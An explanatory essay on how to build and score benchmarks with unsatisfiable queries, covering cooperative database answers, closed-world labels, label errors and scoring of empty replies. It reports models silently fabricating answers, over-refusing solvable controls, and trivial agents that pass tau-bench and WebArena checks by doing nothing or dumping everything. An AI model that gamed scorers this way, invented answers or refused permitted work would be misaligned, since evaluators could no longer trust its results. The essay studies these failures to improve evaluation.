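Database researchers studied uninformative empty answers decades before language models. Kaplan, in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978), imagined someone asking which departments that sell knives also sell blade sharpeners, when no department sells knives. "None" is correct, but it leaves the person believing that some department sells knives.

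Kaplan called this belief a presumption of the question, meaning that it follows from every direct answer except one. Any answer other than "none" would imply that a department sells knives. A presupposition is stronger because it follows from every direct answer. For example, "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" presupposes that John takes lessons.

Kaplan calls a system "stonewalling" if it never corrects a user's mistaken beliefs. In one imagined exchange, a user asks which students failed a course in spring 1977 and gets an empty list. The user learns only on the fourth question that nobody taught the course that term.

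Kaplan's system, CO-OP, represented a question as a network of sets joined by relations. Only when the full query returned nothing, CO-OP ran each connected part as a separate query and reported a smallest part that also returned nothing. For a question about which students got Fs in linguistics courses, it could report that it had found no linguistics courses.

Sometimes each part of a query had matches and only the combination failed. In a sample session on a real research database, a user asked what NASA Headquarters sponsored in numerical methods. CO-OP found no matches and no false presumption in the question. It reported the empty result and offered to list everything NASA Headquarters did sponsor. *Cooperative Responses from a Portable Natural Language Query System* (1982) is Kaplan's longer journal article on this approach.

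Godfrey (1994), in *Minimization in Cooperative Response to Failing Database Queries*, analysed how hard it is to find the part of a failing query that is at fault. Such a part, called a minimal failing subquery, returns nothing but would return something if any one of its conditions were removed. For a query with N conditions, finding one takes at most N further queries.

One way to find the clash is to remove each condition in turn and restore it if the query then returns results. Suppose the García Márquez query has a third condition, that the title contains no city name. Without the city condition the result is still empty, so that condition stays out. Removing the date condition then returns three books, and removing the letter condition instead returns five, so both are restored. The clash is therefore between the letter and the date. Finding many such minimal failing subqueries is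 much harder. Godfrey proved that finding about N of them is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast on all long queries.

In logic, this idea is called a minimal unsatisfiable subset, a set of constraints that cannot all be met together but could be if any one were removed. Liffiton and Sakallah warn in *Algorithms for Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets of Constraints* that finding one such subset may not be enough, and compare it to explaining why a sieve doesn't hold water by pointing at a single hole.

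Suppose a user searches KITAB's list of García Márquez's books for a title that starts with L, ends with s, and dates from 1990 to 1994. No title starting with L ends with s or dates from those years, so the L constraint clashes with each of the other two. A user told only about the date clash might widen the date range and still find nothing. The user can repair both clashes by dropping the L constraint, which leaves four books, or by dropping the other two. Liffiton and Sakallah call such repairs minimal correction subsets. Each must remove at least one constraint from every clash, and their algorithm uses this fact to work out all the clashes from the repairs.

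Three constraints can also conflict when any two of them can be met together. A query might ask for a García Márquez title that starts with C, ends with s, and dates from 2001 to 2005. *Collected Novellas* (1990) meets the first two constraints, *Conversations with Gabriel Garcia Marquez* meets the first and third, and two other titles meet the second and third. No title meets all three, but it would be false to reply that two of the constraints conflict with each other.

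*A property-registry contract for retrieve-or-refuse thermal-mechanical lattice search* (2026) applies these methods to a catalogue of engineered lattice structures. The system returns either matching entries or an empty result with a diagnosis. A program computes the diagnosis from the query and the catalogue, so a language model cannot make up the reason. The program diagnoses queries of at most eight constraints because the work grows exponentially with the number of constraints. A simpler method removes one constraint at a time and records which removals bring back results. It finds nothing if the query contains two separate clashes, because removing any one constraint leaves at least one clash in place.

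An empty result may also come from a mistranslated request. If a model turns "1990 to 1994" into "1990 to 1904" before it searches, the query will look unsatisfiable. The method in *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) addresses this by showing the model a minimal set of conflicting constraints. The model then either corrects its translation or leaves it unchanged, in which case the system reports that the problem has no solution.

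A helpful answer to the García Márquez query would be that three titles start with L (1955, 1985 and 2002) and five books date from 1990 to 1994, but no book meets both constraints. The user can then decide which constraint to relax.

*TREK* (2026), a travel-planning benchmark, tests for such explanations. It includes 267 impossible tasks, and the model has to give the right reason for refusing. In a third of them, the request names a hotel, attraction or car type that isn't in the database. The rest are closer to cases where constraints can be met separately but not together. Either both cities exist but no flight connects them, or the budget is too small for the trip.

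### Do models notice the clash?

Models can often recognise a contradiction when asked to look for one. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added contradictory constraints to 100 detailed writing instructions to produce 864 instructions with one conflict each. The original instructions served as solvable controls. When asked whether an instruction contained a conflict, DeepSeek-R1 reached an average F1 of 91.5 percent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3 percent, compared with 49.4 percent for random guessing. F1 penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms.

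Conflicts within one type of constraint, such as two different required lengths, were easier to detect than conflicts between types. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7 percent on the first kind and 74.6 percent on the second. KITAB's two-constraint queries all mix types, and detecting a conflict in them also requires facts about the books.

When asked only to carry out an instruction with conflicting constraints, the models rarely mentioned the conflict. With one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without comment in 97.5 percent of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best but alerted the user in only 45 percent, usually by asking for clarification. A model's failure to mention a conflict is therefore poor evidence that it can't detect one. A designer can distinguish failure to detect from failure to report by also asking the model directly whether the constraints are compatible.

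Longer chains of constraints are harder to check. *SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turns logical formulas into 2,100 short puzzles and tests whether models can tell if all the conditions can hold together. One example has four conditions: Carol performs rock, Alice does not perform jazz, Bob performs jazz if Carol performs rock, and Alice performs jazz if Bob does. Any three of these conditions can hold together, but not all four.

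The hard puzzles have 31 to 50 conditions. The results for some of the models on these were:

| Model | Satisfiable puzzles | Unsatisfiable puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 18.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.5% | 42.1% |
| o4-mini | 91.1% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.4% | 83.6% |
| Average of all models tested | 67.3% | 39.3% |

Random guessing would score 50 percent in each column. GPT-4o scored far lower on the unsatisfiable puzzles because it usually answered "satisfiable", and its accuracy on all the hard puzzles was exactly 50 percent. If the test had included only the satisfiable puzzles, GPT-4o's 81.1 percent accuracy on them would have looked like skill.

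Wei and colleagues suggest that unsatisfiable puzzles are harder because a model has to rule out every possible assignment, whereas one example proves a puzzle satisfiable. But the models often labelled a puzzle satisfiable without having such an example. Across all difficulty levels, Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled 83.0 percent of the satisfiable puzzles correctly but supported only 46.1 percent with valid reasoning. For unsatisfiable puzzles the figures were 66.4 and 61.1 percent, so it could usually explain the clashes it reported. GPT-4o judged these explanations by comparing them with a minimal unsatisfiable subset. Humans checked a sample of its judgements and found 93 percent correct.

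DeepSeek-R1 did better on the hard unsatisfiable puzzles than on the satisfiable ones, so not every model is biased towards answering "satisfiable". All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Unlike KITAB's prompts, the prompt for these puzzles included a note that a puzzle might be unsatisfiable and a label for that answer.

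## How can a designer be sure that nothing satisfies the query?

KITAB has no García Márquez book dated between 1971 and 1978, so a query for books he first published from 1974 to 1978 is unsatisfiable in its data. But *The Autumn of the Patriarch* came out in 1975. KITAB dates it to 2008, presumably the year of a later edition, so the scorer would mark a model wrong for correctly naming it.

Running a filter shows that no record meets the constraints. To conclude that no book meets them, the designer also has to assume that the records are complete and correct.

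### Closed and open worlds

In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) described the closed-world assumption, under which any fact that does not follow from the data is false. Under the open-world assumption, such a fact is unknown. Reiter's first example is an airline's database. Someone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse will conclude that the flight doesn't connect the two cities.

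A smaller example has four teachers, a to d, and three students, A to C. The data show that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. Suppose the query is "Who does not teach B?" Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is c and d. Under the open-world assumption, there is no answer, because the data don't rule out that c or d teaches B. To get an answer, somebody would have to record all eight pairs that don't hold, as well as the four that do. Negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones, so people record only the positive ones and treat the rest as false.

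This convention assumes complete knowledge of the subject. If nobody knows whether a teaches C, leaving the pair out still implies that a does not teach C. An airline knows all its own flights, but no catalogue is certain to contain every book an author has written.

The closed-world assumption can lead to contradictions. Suppose a catalogue records that a book came out in either 1969 or 1970. Neither year follows from the data, so closed-world reasoning treats both as false, which contradicts the record. Reiter showed that consistent data made up of plain facts and if-then rules, with no either-or statements, never cause this problem. KITAB avoids it by giving each book a single year, but its data then don't record any doubt about the year.

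NIST more cautiously described some TREC questions as having no *known* correct answer, which allows for one that the assessors missed.

### What one missing book does

Suppose an author has written four books whose titles start with L, and the catalogue lacks one. A model that lists all four still gets a precision of 75 percent. Now suppose the missing book is the author's only title that starts with R. The query for R looks unsatisfiable, so a model that names the book appears to have invented it. A model that can't recall the book and abstains gets full credit, so the gap in the catalogue reverses the ranking of the two models.

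A false record causes the opposite error. KITAB's list for García Márquez includes "Harvard Diss Romance Set", dated 1942, when he was a teenager. KITAB therefore counts this title as a correct answer to a query for his books from 1940 to 1944, and a model that rightly abstained would appear to over-refuse.

To estimate the effect of missing books, Abdin and colleagues sampled 200 queries for each model and searched the web for the titles they had marked as not by the author. At least one of these titles was in fact by the author in 10 of the GPT-4 queries (5 percent) and 12 of the GPT-3.5 queries (6 percent). The researchers treat these percentages as an upper bound on how much missing books distort the irrelevant-title rate, because a query with one wrongly marked title may contain many correctly marked ones.

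For unsatisfiable queries, the figures could be too high or too low. They could be too high because a missing book changes the label only if it meets the constraint. For example, a real García Márquez book that starts with B is a wrong answer to the Q query even if KITAB lacks it. But the check could find only missing books that a model happened to name, and it couldn't catch errors like the 2008 date because KITAB lists that novel as the author's, so the figures could also be too low.

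Abdin and colleagues give no separate figure for unsatisfiable queries. If 5 percent of KITAB's roughly 694 unsatisfiable queries had an overlooked answer, about 35 labels would be wrong, and a model with perfect knowledge of the books would appear to fail on all 35. Those errors would matter a great deal when two good models differ by three percentage points, though they would hardly matter when models fail on half the queries.

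### Four ways to secure the label

The simplest remedy is to put the whole list in the prompt. KITAB's supplied-list prompt asks for books "in this list", so the closed-world assumption holds by definition. Even the 2008 date causes no problem, because the model can read it. But the query then tests only the model's ability to filter the list.

Even with a complete list, the designer needs exact rules for applying the constraints. In KITAB's list of Michael Scott's books, only *The Necromancer* could count as starting with N, so a query for N is unsatisfiable if "The" counts as part of the title and satisfiable if it doesn't. KITAB also allows word counts to be off by one, so its correct answers for Scott's four-word titles include *Irish Hero Tales*, which has three words. An unsatisfiable word count therefore has to differ by at least two from the length of every title.

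PhantomBench relies on a search instead. To create technical terms, Jung and Gonen replace half the words of a real term with invented words made by joining pieces of real ones. For example, "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry", using pieces of "enteric" and "macromolecule". To create names of events, creative works and places, they attach a rare phrase, such as "Wagner", to a common pattern, such as "Battle for". They then search their 2.3-trillion-token collection, Dolma, for each name in four styles of capitalisation and discard any name with even one exact match, which leaves more than 60,000 names.

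The search can show that a string of words is absent, but the thing it describes may still exist. One of the surviving terms is "levamisole dermatitis", and levamisole is a drug that can cause skin reactions. A doctor could sensibly explain the phrase as skin inflammation caused by the drug, but the benchmark would count that explanation as a hallucination. Two people rated a sample of the names for plausibility and specificity, but they did not judge whether the things exist. Jung and Gonen acknowledge that Dolma may lack some real concepts and that its text ends in 2023.

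Software packages are closer to Reiter's airline. Programmers usually install JavaScript packages from npm, a public registry, and Rust packages from crates.io, and they can't install a package from a registry that doesn't have it. Dasu and colleagues checked names against registry snapshots and wrote a one-sentence memo for each request, explaining why nobody can satisfy it. For example, the memo for a request to use `serde_ultra` records that crates.io has never had a package with that name.

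A registry lookup doesn't cover private packages, which a company may keep on its own servers. A match also doesn't prove that the package the query describes exists. For example, one model recommended installing `pywfm` to read files from an oscilloscope. Python's registry has a package by that name, but it is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015.

Mathematical proof gives the strongest guarantee because it doesn't rely on a catalogue or search that could miss something. For example, a request for a program that makes every file smaller without losing information cannot be satisfied. There are 2ⁿ possible files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, counting the empty file, so at least two files would have to shrink to the same result, and the program could not restore both.

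An impossibility theorem can fail to cover the request as written. Dasu and colleagues include a request for a consensus module that "guarantees agreement" in a fully asynchronous network, one with no limit on message delays, even if one node crashes. In their memo, they cite a theorem that no deterministic protocol is guaranteed to terminate under these conditions. But the request mentions neither determinism nor termination. Some protocols never let two nodes settle on different values but may run forever, and others use random choices to finish with probability 1. Computer scientists usually count termination as part of consensus, so labeling the request unsatisfiable is defensible, but a model could meet the literal request. Adding "deterministic" and "always terminates" to the request would make the theorem apply.

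### How labels expire

KITAB, from 2023, has no García Márquez title that starts with U, so a query for one was unsatisfiable in its data. The query gained a real answer in March 2024, when publishers brought out his novel *Until August* in English, ten years after his death. A designer can prevent this by adding a cut-off date to the query, such as "published before 2023". New books then can't satisfy it, though somebody may still find an old one that the catalogue lacks.

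Unregistered package names are more likely to stop working as controls because anyone can register one in minutes. Dasu and colleagues note that their labels depend on the state of the registries when they generated the requests. Publishing such a benchmark also gives attackers a list of names that models are known to recommend. A designer should therefore record the date of each lookup, repeat the lookups before every new evaluation, and drop any name that has since been registered.

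Some "impossible" algorithms are impossible only if a conjecture holds. Dasu and colleagues distinguish absolute impossibilities, which hold at all times, from relative ones, which could in principle become possible. They class a polynomial-time solver for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, as relative, but a 1.5-approximation for vertex cover as absolute. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Vertex cover asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link, and the approximation may use up to 1.5 times as many points. Exhaustive search solves vertex cover exactly, so the claim must be about fast algorithms. But a polynomial-time 3-SAT solver would also yield a polynomial-time exact solution to vertex cover, so if such a solver could become possible, a fast 1.5-approximation could too.

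In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two widely used hardness assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis held that no algorithm could lower the exponent below 2. The paper lowers it to 1.9992. A similar hypothesis set the exponent at 3 for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network, and the paper lowers that exponent to 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the underlying algorithm and verified the main results in the proof checker Lean.

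Suppose a benchmark had included a request for a 3SUM algorithm that runs in O(n^1.9995) time, labeled "impossible". The new O(n^1.9992) algorithm would make that label wrong, even though n^1.9992 is only about 1 percent smaller than n² for a million numbers, ignoring constant factors. If the benchmark had also included a request for O(n^1.5) time, the designer would have to relabel it "unknown" or remove it, because the new algorithm isn't that fast but the hypothesis that ruled out such a speed no longer holds.

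The two kinds of expiry affect old results differently. A package that appears in 2027 did not exist in 2026, so scores from 2026 remain valid. The 3SUM label was wrong from the start, although nobody knew it, so a designer would have to correct both the label and the old scores.

Refuting one conjecture can also invalidate many labels at once. Researchers had linked a long list of problems, including finding the second-shortest simple path in a network, by showing that either all of them could be solved in truly subcubic time (with an exponent below 3) or none could. They had used these links mainly to argue that the problems were hard. The new algorithm speeds up all of them. A benchmark with ten labels derived from the same hypothesis would have lost all ten. The result does not affect the conjecture about the satisfiability of general logical formulas, but labels that rest on that conjecture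 remain provisional too.

A label based on a theorem stays correct, provided the request includes the theorem's conditions. For example, 3SUM methods that learn about the numbers only by testing whether weighted sums of up to three of them are positive, negative or zero provably need on the order of n² tests. The algorithm by Alman and Vassilevska Williams does not contradict this theorem, because it does not rely only on such tests. A request for a faster method *of that restricted kind* is still unsatisfiable.

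### Checking labels by hand

Barali and Paudel's documents include 105 that contain no item of the requested kind, such as emails without a request. To decide which documents were empty, Barali and Paudel revised existing annotations under written counting rules. They then tested the resulting lists by each counting the items in 40 documents without seeing the lists. One matched the list's count on 35 documents and the other on 38, both above the 85 percent threshold they had registered in advance.

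In an earlier round, the matches were much lower, at 72.5 and 65.0 percent. The item definitions were then only one line long and did not settle common cases, such as whether a request that appears twice counts once. Barali and Paudel extended five definitions, drew 25 new documents for the affected datasets, and kept 15 earlier documents for the others. Even in the second round, at least one of them marked 15 of the 40 documents as unclear. For skills in job advertisements, they matched only two and three of five documents.

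The recount covered 40 documents, so its match rate of 87.5 percent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 74 to 95 percent. The two counters had also written the rules, so outsiders might agree less often. A later check of 400 list entries from the models' answers found five true items that the lists had missed. Barali and Paudel corrected the lists and recalculated the results, which barely changed. Publishing results under both the original and the corrected labels is a good way to show how much the errors matter.

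Written rules helped in another project too. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) re-examined 450 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries. The original annotators had all failed to find answers to these questions. New annotators looked for answers anywhere on the web and sorted the questions into categories. They agreed on about 70 percent at first, and on over 90 percent of new samples after settling common confusions.

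For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues hired additional crowdworkers to answer every question in the development and test sets, collecting an average of 4.8 answers per question. The majority decided whether a question was answerable, and ties counted as answerable. This is the right way to break ties for a negative control, because a question stays in the unanswerable group only if most workers failed to find an answer. But the workers had about a minute per question, so they could all miss the same obscure answer.

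### What audits found

*AGent* (2023), which describes a method for generating unanswerable questions automatically, puts SQuAD 2.0's error rate at 7 percent. In a manual check of the method's output, 1 of 100 questions based on SQuAD and 2 of 100 based on another dataset, HotpotQA, were answerable. Samples of this size can't establish a very low error rate, because one error in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5 percent.

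*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports problems with up to 30 percent of examples in reading datasets that include SQuAD 2.0. Most involve questions with too many acceptable answers to list, so the figure does not measure how often "unanswerable" labels are wrong. But some unanswerable questions were ambiguous or meaningless. A crowdworker created one of them, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", by changing "is" to "isn't" in an older question. The passage contains no answer, so the label is arguably correct, but the question is a poor negative control. A model may abstain just because the question makes no sense.

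Other audits start from cases where a system disagreed with the label. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) examined 100 such cases, half from SQuAD and half from Natural Questions. Annotation errors explained 26 percent of them and were especially common among Natural Questions items labelled unanswerable. This doesn't mean 26 percent of all labels are wrong, because wrong labels are more likely to produce disagreements.

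*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a long-document benchmark, acknowledges the same limitation. Its corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently and got wrong, so the error rate of the whole benchmark remains unmeasured. KITAB's manual check has the same bias because it covered only titles that the scorer had rejected. If a model abstains on a query whose only answer is missing from the catalogue, its response matches the label, so nobody looks further. To find such cases, a designer has to draw queries labelled unsatisfiable at random and search for answers to each one, regardless of how the models replied.

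## How should an answer be scored when the correct list is empty?

The correct answer to a query for García Márquez titles that start with Q is an empty list. The score for that answer is undefined under the usual formulas for scoring lists, because they divide by zero.

### Precision, recall and F1

Let G be the correct list, S the list that the model returns, and |S ∩ G| the number of titles in both. Then:

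- precision: P = |S ∩ G| / |S|
- recall: R = |S ∩ G| / |G|
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when precision and recall are both high

Suppose a model answers the query about L with four titles, including two of the three correct ones. Its precision is 2/4, its recall is 2/3 and its F1 is 4/7, or about 0.57.

For the Q query, G has no titles, so recall is 0/0 whatever the model returns. Precision is 0 if the model lists anything and 0/0 if it lists nothing. F1 can also be written as 2|S ∩ G| / (|S| + |G|), which gives 0 for any non-empty list but 0/0 for the empty list, so only the correct answer has no score.

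A scorer can replace 0/0 with 0, replace it with 1, or leave the query out. A model that has an F1 of 0.5 on each of nine ordinary queries and correctly returns nothing on a tenth, unsatisfiable one would average 0.45, 0.55 or 0.50, respectively. Using 0 is the worst choice, because abstaining then scores no higher than inventing thirty titles. Using 1 makes sense because S and G are identical, and identical lists score 1 everywhere else. SQuAD 2.0 follows this convention, so a program that always abstained could score 48.9 on it.

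Adding up the counts from all queries before dividing avoids most of the problem. If a model lists the three correct L titles and three false Q titles, its pooled precision is 3/6, compared with 3/3 for a model that lists only the L titles. False titles on unsatisfiable queries lower the score, but a correct abstention doesn't raise it.

### KITAB's measures

Abdin and colleagues score each reply by comparing its entries with the list of the author's books. An entry matches a book if either title contains the other or if the two are at least 80 percent alike, and several entries for one book count once. The irrelevant, satisfied and unsatisfied measures are shares of the entries, and an unsatisfied entry is a real title that breaks the constraint. A reply is "all correct" if its satisfied share and its completeness (KITAB's name for recall) are both 1.

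For the Q query, these definitions give:

| Measure | One invented title | One real title with the wrong letter | Empty reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 1 | 0 | 0/0 |
| Satisfied | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |
| Unsatisfied | 0 | 1 | 0/0 |
| Completeness | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 |
| All correct | no | no | undefined |

Abdin and colleagues state no rule for the last column, but their published averages give some evidence of one. KITAB has 611 one-constraint queries for titles that contain a city name, apparently one for each author. Many authors have no such title, so this group probably contains a large part of the unsatisfiable queries. Without a supplied list, GPT-4's answers were fully correct for 31 percent of these queries, compared with at most 11 percent for any other type. For two-constraint queries that included a city name, nearly all of which should have an answer, the figure was 1 percent,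 a larger drop than for any other type.

The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 often returned nothing when asked for city names and the scorer counted this as fully correct. This would also explain part of the sharp rise in irrelevant titles when a second constraint is added to the city name, since an empty reply contains no irrelevant titles.

This is only an inference from averages. Anyone who uses KITAB can check it by running an empty reply to the Q query through the scorer. Testing "none" and "N/A" would also help, because the matching rule could misclassify both. KITAB strips punctuation from its catalogue titles. If the scorer does the same to replies, "N/A" becomes "na", which occurs inside *News of a Kidnapping*, so the reply would count as a real book with the wrong letter. No García Márquez title contains "none", so that reply would count as an irrelevant book.

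### Newer list benchmarks

Recent benchmarks have the same gap. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, present 900 research tasks for systems that search the web, most of which call for a complete list. They sort replies into four categories that they describe as disjoint:

- fully correct, if S = G
- fully incorrect, if S and G have nothing in common
- partially correct, if S contains some of G but not all
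- correct with extraneous answers, if S contains all of G and something else

When the correct list G is empty, the scoring categories overlap. An empty reply S is fully correct because S = G, and also fully incorrect because two empty sets have no items in common. A reply with one invented item is fully incorrect because it shares no items with G, and also "correct with extraneous answers" because the empty set is a subset of every set.

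The grader is a language model instructed to return "NULL" if either the correct answer or the reply is empty. One task is to list the years from 2020 to 2023 in which Nvidia's share price grew by more than 125 percent and US GDP by more than 2.5 percent. Raising 125 to 1,000 would make the task unsatisfiable, but the grader would then return "NULL" for every reply, right or wrong.

In *Ko-WideSearch*, Jeong (2026) asks models to fill in whole tables of 8 to 46 rows about Korean subjects. Jeong marks the cells that truly have no value and leaves them out of the scoring, so a model is not penalized for inventing a value for one. Scoring these cells separately would turn them into small negative controls.

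### Scores that stay defined

The simplest score for a set of unsatisfiable queries is the share of replies that contain at least one entry. Its denominator is the number of queries, so it is never 0/0.

That share is the same whether an answer contains one false title or thirty. The number of excess entries captures the difference, and on an unsatisfiable query it equals the length of the list. A single very long list, like GPT-4's series of "Crimson Clown" titles, can dominate the mean, so a designer should also report the median.

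For requests that ask for a program or an explanation rather than a list, Dasu and colleagues report a hallucination rate and a refusal rate. The two don't add up to 100 percent because some replies are neither hallucinations nor refusals. For example, if a request misspells the name of a real package, a model can use the correct name without comment. Counting everything except refusals as hallucinations would include this sensible reply.

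### Sorting the replies

Before computing any of these rates, somebody has to decide what each reply amounts to. A reasonable set of rules is:

| Reply | Unsatisfiable query | Solvable control |
|---|---|---|
| Empty list, "none" or "N/A" | correct | over-refusal |
| "I don't know" | correct, but recorded separately | over-refusal, recorded separately |
| "There may be none", then a false title in the list | wrong | wrong |
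| Unreadable reply | failure of its own kind | failure of its own kind |
| No answer before the output limit | failure of its own kind | failure of its own kind |

"N/A" names no book, so it is not a false title even when the model puts it on line 1 of KITAB's numbered template.

"None exists" and "I don't know" are both abstentions, but they mean different things. If one of the author's titles does fit, "none exists" is false, while "I don't know" may be honest. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a language model to sort replies into "unanswerable", "abstain" and "answer". The instructions tell this judge to label only what the reply says, regardless of whether the question really has an answer.

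Dasu and colleagues count a response as a hallucination if it gives a warning and then attempts a solution anyway. The same rule suits lists, because a person or program that copies the list will get the false title without the warning. The warning is still worth recording, since it shows that the model detected a problem. The rule doesn't cover a sentence such as "No title starts with Q, but *Love in the Time of Cholera* is his best-known love story", because it doesn't offer the novel as an answer.

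A scorer that only counts titles will treat an unfinished reply as an abstention. KITAB limited replies without a supplied list to 400 tokens, including the reasons for each book. A model that reached the limit before starting its final list would appear to have returned nothing.

Dasu and colleagues ran into this problem with their automatic judge. It was given the reply and a note explaining why the task was impossible, and it often labelled an empty reply a refusal. They therefore added a fixed rule that a reply that reaches the output limit without an answer counts as degenerate output, a form of hallucination in their scheme. The rule affected only 33 of 6,137 replies, but it raised one model's hallucination rate by about five percentage points. Putting such replies in a separate category would avoid counting them as either refusals or fabrications.

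### How reliable is an automatic judge?

A program can count the entries in a well-formed list, but deciding whether a paragraph abstains usually takes a person or a language model. Dasu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, whose labels matched their own on 130 of the 138 replies they compared (94 percent).

Chance alone would produce about 33 percent agreement, given how often the people and the judge used each of the three labels. Cohen's kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (0.94 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement.

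This figure may be a little high. The researchers first labelled the replies without seeing the judge's output, but then re-examined only the cases where they and the judge disagreed, so any mistake that both had made would have remained. The judge also did much worse at finer distinctions. When it and the researchers both called a reply a hallucination, they agreed on its type, such as confident fabrication or a warning followed by code, in only 67 percent of cases.

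The judge found every refusal, but it also labelled 3 of the 45 hallucinations as refusals. Such errors make a model look more careful than it is.

### Agents that do nothing

Scoring can fail even when every label is right. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an AI agent plays a customer service worker who can look up and change records, while a language model plays the customer. After the conversation, the benchmark compares the final database with the correct one. Some requests are deliberately impossible under company rules, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. For these, the correct final database is the same as the starting one, so an agent that does nothing also matches it.

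Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that does nothing passes all these tasks, which make up 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks. Such an agent doesn't read the rules or tell any customer that the ticket can't be changed, yet on the airline tasks it beat an agent based on GPT-4o, which passed 35 percent.

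WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, has a similar flaw. The correct answer to some tasks is "N/A", and Zhu and colleagues found that the benchmark's language model judge accepts an empty reply to these tasks as correct.

An agent can also pass some tests by returning everything. A few τ-bench tasks check only whether the reply contains certain text from the database, so an agent that prints the whole database passes them. The equivalent in KITAB would be a model that answers every query with all 31 García Márquez titles. It would have perfect recall on the L query and 31 excess entries on the Q query.

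Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark designers to report the score of a trivial agent. For a list benchmark, it is worth running one agent that always returns nothing and another that returns every candidate. Their scores show readers how much of its score a model could get without any skill, though reporting them doesn't repair the benchmark. Designers could repair the ticket task by having the scorer check that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer why the change is impossible.

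### Why solvable controls are needed

Solvable controls detect a model that replies "none" to everything, and they work best when they differ as little as possible from the unsatisfiable queries. For the Q query, a good control is the same query with the letter M, because KITAB has only one García Márquez title that starts with M, *Memories of My Melancholy Whores*. The L query is a less exact match because any of three titles would give the model a hit.

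Dasu and colleagues made 91 controls by changing their impossible requests just enough to make them possible. One impossible request was for agreement in a network with no limit on message delays, and its control adds timing assumptions under which known methods work. Models refused almost none of the controls, so Dasu and colleagues could rule out general caution as the explanation for the refusals they saw elsewhere.

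The following invented example has 100 unsatisfiable queries and 100 solvable controls. A reply to a control is a hit if it names a correct title, and a reply to an unsatisfiable query is a false alarm if it names any title. Sensitivity is the share of controls with a hit, and specificity is the share of unsatisfiable queries without a false alarm.

| | Careful model | Guesser | Always "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
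| Controls: hits | 80 | 85 | 0 |
| Controls: only wrong titles | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Controls: over-refusals | 15 | 0 | 100 |
| Unsatisfiable: false alarms | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Unsatisfiable: correct abstentions | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Specificity | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Right answers out of 200 | 170 | 85 | 100 |

The guesser scores highest on the controls, while the model that always says "none" scores highest on the unsatisfiable queries. The model that always says "none" also beats the guesser in the combined total, although a user would learn nothing from its answers. Because the total also depends on the mix of queries, a designer should report sensitivity and specificity separately.

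Scoring matched pairs is stricter. If a model earns a point only when it gets both the Q query and the M query right, the guesser and the always-"none" model both score zero. The careful model gets between 70 and 80 of the 100 pairs right, depending on how many of its errors fall in the same pairs.

KITAB's test with a single supplied book already has such pairs. GPT-4's overall accuracy on city names was 56 percent, so it could have answered both prompts correctly in as few as 12 percent of the pairs.

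The table's criterion for a hit is also lenient, since one correct title is enough. A scorer should therefore still report precision and recall on the controls, where the correct list is not empty.

### Does right-or-wrong grading reward guessing?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary benchmarks help keep invented answers common. Their explanation has two parts, one for each main stage of training.

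In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It can't work out facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous. Kalai and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the share of such facts that a model gets wrong after this stage should be at least about the share that appear only once in its training text. If 20 percent of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

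Later training could teach the model to reply "I don't know". But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Developers who train and select models for high scores will therefore favour models that guess. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained made-up information.

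They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, one point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know". The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p > t. With t = 0.75, the penalty for a mistake is 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) At 80 percent confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60 percent, it is −0.6, so the model should abstain. At t = 0, there is no penalty, so guessing is always worthwhile.

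The same scheme can score lists without dividing by zero. A scorer could add one point for each correct title and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each false one. At t = 0.75, a reply with the three L titles earns 3 points, an empty reply to the Q query earns 0, and each false Q title loses 3. A model should include only titles to which it assigns a probability above 75 percent.

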